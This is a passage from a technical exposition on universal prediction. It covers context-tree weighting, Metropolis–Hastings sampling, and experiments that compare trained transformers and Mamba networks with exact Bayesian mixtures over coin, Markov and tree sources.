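| 0, 1 | 1 and 1 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| 1, 1 | 1 and 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 2 and 2 | 3/128 | 7/256 |
| 1 | 2 and 1 | 1/16 | 1/16 |
| none | 4 and 3 | 5/2048 | 17/8192 |

The entry 7/256, for example, is half of 3/128 plus half of $\frac12\cdot\frac1{16}$. Averaging the five trees directly gives the same result at the root, 17/8192. The tree without memory has weight 1/2 and probability 5/2048. The other four have weight 1/8 each, and their probabilities are 3/2048, 3/2048, 4/2048 and 4/2048.

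To forecast the next outcome, the learner assumes it is a 1 and recalculates. The sequence ended in 0, 0, so only three rows change: the root, the context 0, and the context 0, 0. Dividing the new root value, 71/65536, by the old one gives a forecast of 71/136, or about 0.52. With a memory of up to ten rounds, the learner updates 11 rows per outcome to average over more than $10^{181}$ trees. The total computation grows in proportion to the length of the sequence.

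The weights favour small trees. Every decision to stop or split halves the weight, so a tree with $L$ contexts adds at most $2L-1$ bits of regret. For the three-context source above, with a maximum memory of ten and a million outcomes, the tree adds 5 bits and the three unknown probabilities add at most 30.5. A learner that estimates a separate probability for each of the 1,024 contexts has a regret of thousands of bits on the same source. The bound holds for every sequence of any length. It relies on the add-½ rule, whose regret is at most $\frac12\log_2 n + 1$ bits on every coin. Uniform weights on the probabilities have no such bound, since the regret of Laplace's rule grows like $\log_2 n$ when the coin always lands on the same side.

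Kontoyiannis and colleagues extend the method to any number of symbols, with a constant that sets how strongly the weights favour small trees, and show how to find the most probable trees exactly. They apply it to a recording of nerve-cell activity with about four million entries, allowing memories of up to 1,500 time steps. Later work, including *Adaptive Context Tree Weighting* (2012) and *Universal Estimation of the Fisher Information for Processes with Memory* (2026), still combines add-½ counting with the recursion.

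### Sampling for everything else

When neither shortcut applies, the learner can estimate the mixture's forecast by drawing sources at random according to their posterior weights and averaging what they forecast. This seems to need the very integral that is missing, but the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm avoids it by using only ratios of weights. It starts from some parameter $\theta$ and proposes a small random step to $\theta'$. It then accepts the step with probability

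$$\min\left(1,\; \frac{w(\theta')P_{\theta'}(z^{t-1})}{w(\theta)P_\theta(z^{t-1})}\right),$$

and otherwise stays where it is. (This is the version for steps that are as likely in one direction as in the other.) The unknown integral would appear in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels. Suppose a coin has given three heads in four tosses and the weights are uniform. The tosses have probability 0.0625 if $\theta = 0.5$ and 0.0864 if $\theta = 0.6$, so the algorithm always accepts a step from 0.5 to 0.6 and accepts the reverse step 72% of the time. After many steps, the share of time it spends in each region approaches that region's posterior weight.

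Frey and colleagues used this algorithm in the simulation described earlier, whose chains have eight unknown probabilities. Each forecast took between a few seconds and a few minutes on an ordinary laptop, depending on the length of the observed sequence. They expect the time to grow roughly in proportion to the number of parameters if the algorithm is well tuned. Counting would have been faster for their chains, so the timing matters mainly for families without such a shortcut, where a learner may have to wait a minute for each symbol. Sampling also adds error, and it is hard to know how many samples are enough.

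### Training on fresh sources

There is another way to get the forecasts without calculating the integral. Draw a parameter $\theta$ from the weights $w$, generate a sequence from $P_\theta$, and train a neural network to forecast each symbol from the earlier ones under log loss. Repeat this with a new $\theta$ for every sequence. Let $R(z^n)$ be the probability that the network's forecasts give to a sequence. Its average loss is

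$$\sum_\theta w(\theta)\sum_{z^n}P_\theta(z^n)\log_2\frac{1}{R(z^n)} = \sum_{z^n}Q(z^n)\log_2\frac{1}{R(z^n)}$$

$$= H(Q) + D(Q\|R).$$

The first step swaps the sums and uses the definition of the mixture, and the second splits the loss into the entropy of $Q$ and a divergence. The entropy does not depend on the network, and the divergence is zero only if $R = Q$. Training therefore pushes the network towards the mixture with weights $w$, even if we never write that mixture down. The weights determine how we sample $\theta$ when we generate training data, so we draw $\theta$ uniformly to get the uniform mixture.

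The argument identifies the best possible network, but a real one may be too small to represent the mixture, or its training may stop too early, so only experiments can show how close it gets. Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, credit Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues with an early test in 2024. Grau-Moya's group trained transformers and LSTMs on random tree sources. Transformers, the basis of most language models, look back over all the earlier symbols, while LSTMs, an older design, carry a running memory forward. Both reached the loss of the context-tree weighting mixture.

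### Coins inside and outside the training family

Feder and Urbanke compare small transformers with exact mixtures, measuring the difference in bits. Their simplest experiment uses two transformers, each with two layers and about 117,000 trainable parameters. They trained each on 1.28 million sequences of coin flips. For one transformer, the coins had heads probability 0.2 or 0.8, equally often. For the other, the heads probability was drawn uniformly. They then tested both on the same new sequences from coins with heads probability 0.2 or 0.8.

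Over 256 predictions, the first network lost 2.293 bits less than the second. The difference between the two exact mixtures was 2.290 bits, and the standard error was 0.015 bits in both cases. The theory in the earlier sections predicts a difference of about 2.28 bits, because on these coins the uniform mixture has a redundancy of about 3.28 bits after 257 tosses and the two-coin mixture has a redundancy of 1 bit. The networks had learned both the family and the weights. On new sequences drawn as in training, each network's total loss was within about 0.002 bits of its mixture's.

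The first network also made nearly the same errors as the mixture on a coin outside the mixture's family. On a coin with heads probability 0.4, the mixture settles on 0.2 and keeps losing 0.151 bits per toss, the same loss as on the 0.6 coin earlier. The network's average regret stayed within 0.04 bits of the mixture's at every length tested.

The network matched the mixture less closely when the coin changed during the sequence. Feder and Urbanke switched the heads probability from 0.2 to 0.8 after 128 tosses. The exact two-coin mixture assumes that the coin never changes, so it needs about 128 more tosses to outweigh the old evidence. The network recovered sooner, and at one point its expected regret was 0.17 bits per toss lower than the mixture's. Training did not penalise this difference, because such sequences almost never occurred in it. The identity above guarantees a match only on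 the sequences that the training distribution produces.

A harder test used 64 symbols. Each symbol stands for a pair of hidden coordinates with eight possible values each, and the two coordinates follow separate Markov chains. In training, the table that translates pairs into symbols was always the same. In the test, the experimenters scrambled the 64 labels without any signal to the network. The coordinates that the network reads off with the old table then influence each other, and no combination of two separate chains can express this. For each test source, the loss that must remain can be calculated from entropies:

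$$H(U'|U) + H(V'|V) - H(U',V'|U,V),$$

where $U$ and $V$ are the coordinates according to the old table and $U'$ and $V'$ are their next values.

For sources that strongly favour a few continuations, this limit averaged 2.237 bits per symbol. After 1,024 symbols, the exact mixture had a regret of 2.299 bits, slightly above the limit, and a two-layer transformer had 2.309. Both had a total loss of about 5.4 bits per symbol, only slightly better than the 6 bits from guessing uniformly over 64 symbols. For a milder family, with continuation probabilities drawn uniformly, the limit was 0.966 bits, and the regret was 1.039 for the mixture and 1.040 for the transformer.

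These tests apply the misspecified case from an earlier section to a network. The network's forecasts approach the best that the training family allows, and a longer sequence does not move them outside that family. A learner that kept separate counts for each of the 64 contexts would eventually learn the scrambled source, since its family contains every chain with a memory of one, but it would need far more than 1,024 symbols to estimate about 4,000 probabilities.

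The close agreement appears only at the end of the sequence. After 32 symbols on the first family, the two-layer transformer's regret was 0.21 bits above the mixture's. With four layers, the difference fell to 0.06 bits.

### When the network has to find the structure

In another experiment, the translation table changes with every sequence. Each of the 16 symbols stands for a pair of coordinates, one with two values and one with eight, and the network has to infer which symbols share a coordinate value. The exact mixture averages over all 259,459,200 distinct tables. Over 1,024 predictions, it lost 27.5 bits more than a mixture given the correct table, which is close to the upper bound for a list with uniform weights, $\log_2 259{,}459{,}200 \approx 27.95$ bits.

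No network can run through 259 million tables, and the small ones did badly. The following table gives the results for two separate training runs of each size:

| Predictor | Training sequences | Regret on the last symbol (bits) | Total loss beyond the exact mixture (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact mixture | none | 0.038 | 0 |
| 2 layers | 6.4 million | 0.143 and 0.134 | 108 and 105 |
| 2 layers | 25.6 million | 0.128 and 0.120 | 100 and 99 |
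| 4 layers | 25.6 million | 0.107 and 0.056 | 89 and 37 |
| 8 layers | 25.6 million | 0.040 and 0.040 | 9.6 and 8.5 |

The two-layer networks were about as good as Laplace's rule in 16 separate contexts, which ignores the pairs and has a regret of 0.124 bits on the last symbol. Four times as much training barely improved them, so their size seems to be the limit. The eight-layer networks, with about 26 million parameters, came close to the mixture at the end of the sequence but did worse in the middle. After 256 symbols they were still 0.022 to 0.025 bits behind on each forecast. By then the data have ruled out many tables but do not yet determine which one is correct, so the average over the remaining tables is hardest to imitate.

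The two four-layer runs had the same design and the same amount of training, but one ended at 0.107 bits and the other at 0.056, so comparisons between runs call for caution. The comparison with eight layers also changes both the size and the learning schedule, so the experiment does not show how much each contributed.

Another family tests whether a network applies what it learns in one context to others. All 64 contexts share a preference for certain symbols, which changes from sequence to sequence. When a symbol appears for the first time, counting in its own context gives a uniform forecast because there is no data yet. The mixture can use what followed other symbols. After 64 symbols of one such source, this let it beat a uniform forecast by 0.799 bits on average, and an eight-layer transformer did so by 0.793 bits. In the same situation, a transformer trained on a family without a shared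 preference forecast almost uniformly, as the mixture over that family does.

Calculating the exact mixture for these comparisons took much more computation than running the trained networks, which give a forecast in one pass. For sequences of 64 symbols, Feder and Urbanke sampled the unknown preference with up to 262,144 draws in each of four random walks, then repeated everything with a second random seed to check the result.

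### How a network can imitate a mixture

For many families, the mixture needs only a summary of the past. The forecast for a coin depends on the numbers of heads and tails, and the forecast for a Markov chain with independent contexts depends on the counts of what followed the current context earlier. Computing the forecast therefore takes two steps, collecting the counts and turning them into a probability. Feder and Urbanke suggest that a transformer divides the work in the same way. In their account, attention finds earlier occurrences of the current context and averages what followed them, and the rest of the network learns to turn the result into a forecast.

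The weights $w$ affect only the second step. After three heads in four tosses, a learner with uniform weights on all coins forecasts heads with probability 0.667, while a learner with equal weights on the 0.2 and 0.8 coins forecasts 0.765, even though both have the same counts. This may explain why the coin networks learned their weights so easily.

In *From Markov to Laplace*, Bondaschi, Rajaraman and colleagues (2025) compared how transformers and Mamba handle the counting. Mamba updates an internal state of fixed size instead of looking back at all the earlier symbols. The researchers generated each sequence from a new Markov chain, drawing every row of its transition probabilities from symmetric Dirichlet weights, so the best possible forecast is the add-$\beta$ rule in each context. A single-layer Mamba matched the add-$\beta$ forecasts closely along the whole test sequence, for memories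 of up to four rounds. A two-layer transformer matched them less closely, and a single-layer transformer failed.

To find out why, the researchers removed parts of the Mamba network one at a time. The essential part was the convolution, which combines each symbol with a few of its neighbours. The full network failed without it, and a network with little else succeeded. For a memory of $k$, the convolution's window must cover at least $k+1$ symbols, because counting needs each context of $k$ symbols together with the symbol that follows it.

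Bondaschi and colleagues describe the add-$\beta$ rule as optimal both on average and in the worst case, but the training result concerns only the average. Training on rows drawn from uniform weights leads to $\beta = 1$, whereas Krichevsky found that 0.5092 is the best worst-case value for forecasting one more toss after a long record. A network trained this way has the same strengths and weaknesses as the weights used to generate its rows. With uniform weights, these include extra loss on very biased coins.

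### Training as a second mixture

Training itself can be seen as universal prediction, an idea Feder and Urbanke attribute to a 2025 framework by themselves and Yaniv Fogel. Before training, a network's adjustable numbers are random, so its architecture defines weights $\rho$ over all the predictors it could become. The extra loss from having to learn a predictor $Q$ is then $\log_2\frac{1}{\rho(B)}$, where $B$ is the set of predictors close to $Q$. This is the region argument from the section on continuous parameters, applied to predictors instead of coins.

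In this picture, a trained network has extra loss from two sources. Within a sequence, it has the mixture's usual redundancy because it does not know $\theta$. It also has to learn the mixture from the training sequences. With $N$ training sequences of $n$ symbols each, this adds roughly $\frac{1}{Nn}\log_2\frac{1}{\rho(B)}$ bits to each forecast, provided that the network is large enough to represent the mixture.

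The experiments with hidden tables fit this description. Doubling the training of an eight-layer network more than halved its distance from the mixture, from 0.0057 to 0.0024 bits, while the distance for two-layer networks stayed near a floor. But two training lengths are too few to establish a rate, and nobody can yet calculate $\rho(B)$ for a transformer. The framework explains the pattern after the fact but doesn't predict how many layers a given family needs.

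### From synthetic sources to language models

All these families are small and artificial. Feder and Urbanke used at most 64 symbols and networks with at most 26 million parameters, and trained some of the networks only once. They also point out that a close match in loss does not show that a network calculates posterior weights. Different internal procedures can produce nearly the same forecasts on typical sequences but different forecasts on unusual ones, as the coin that changed after 128 tosses shows.

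A network also lacks the mixture's guarantee for every source, which holds on every sequence, because training controls only the average loss. If a network loses an extra 100 bits on one sequence in a thousand, its average loss rises by 0.1 bits, which an experimenter who looks only at the average may not notice. Feder and Urbanke likewise expect a network to learn last what the weights $w$ rarely produce.

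For language models there is no stated family and no known $w$. The argument for training assumes that each sequence comes from a new source drawn from a fixed distribution, and internet text is not produced that way. In 2023, Allan Raventós and colleagues, whose work Feder and Urbanke survey, found that networks trained on a limited set of regression problems can behave as if no other problems were possible. The networks behaved as if the problem came from a continuous range only when the training problems were diverse enough.

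A second study from their survey tested language models directly. If a learner averages over sources with independent rounds, its forecast for the next outcome must equal the average of its possible forecasts for the outcome after that, weighted by the probability it gives each next outcome. For example, after two heads, Laplace's rule forecasts heads with probability 3/4. After the next toss the forecast will be 4/5 or 3/5, and $\frac34\cdot\frac45 + \frac14\cdot\frac35 = \frac34$. Fabian Falck and colleagues tested a condition of this kind in 2024 and found that language models violate it. On data from such sources, at least, those models were not forecasting with any mixture of sources with independent rounds, whatever its weights.

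Feder and Urbanke nevertheless derive some expectations for language models from their experiments. One is that the limits of a model's training family should keep hurting its predictions on unfamiliar text, however long the text is. They measured this only on synthetic sources such as the 0.4 coin and the scrambled Markov chains, and testing it on real text would require specifying the family.
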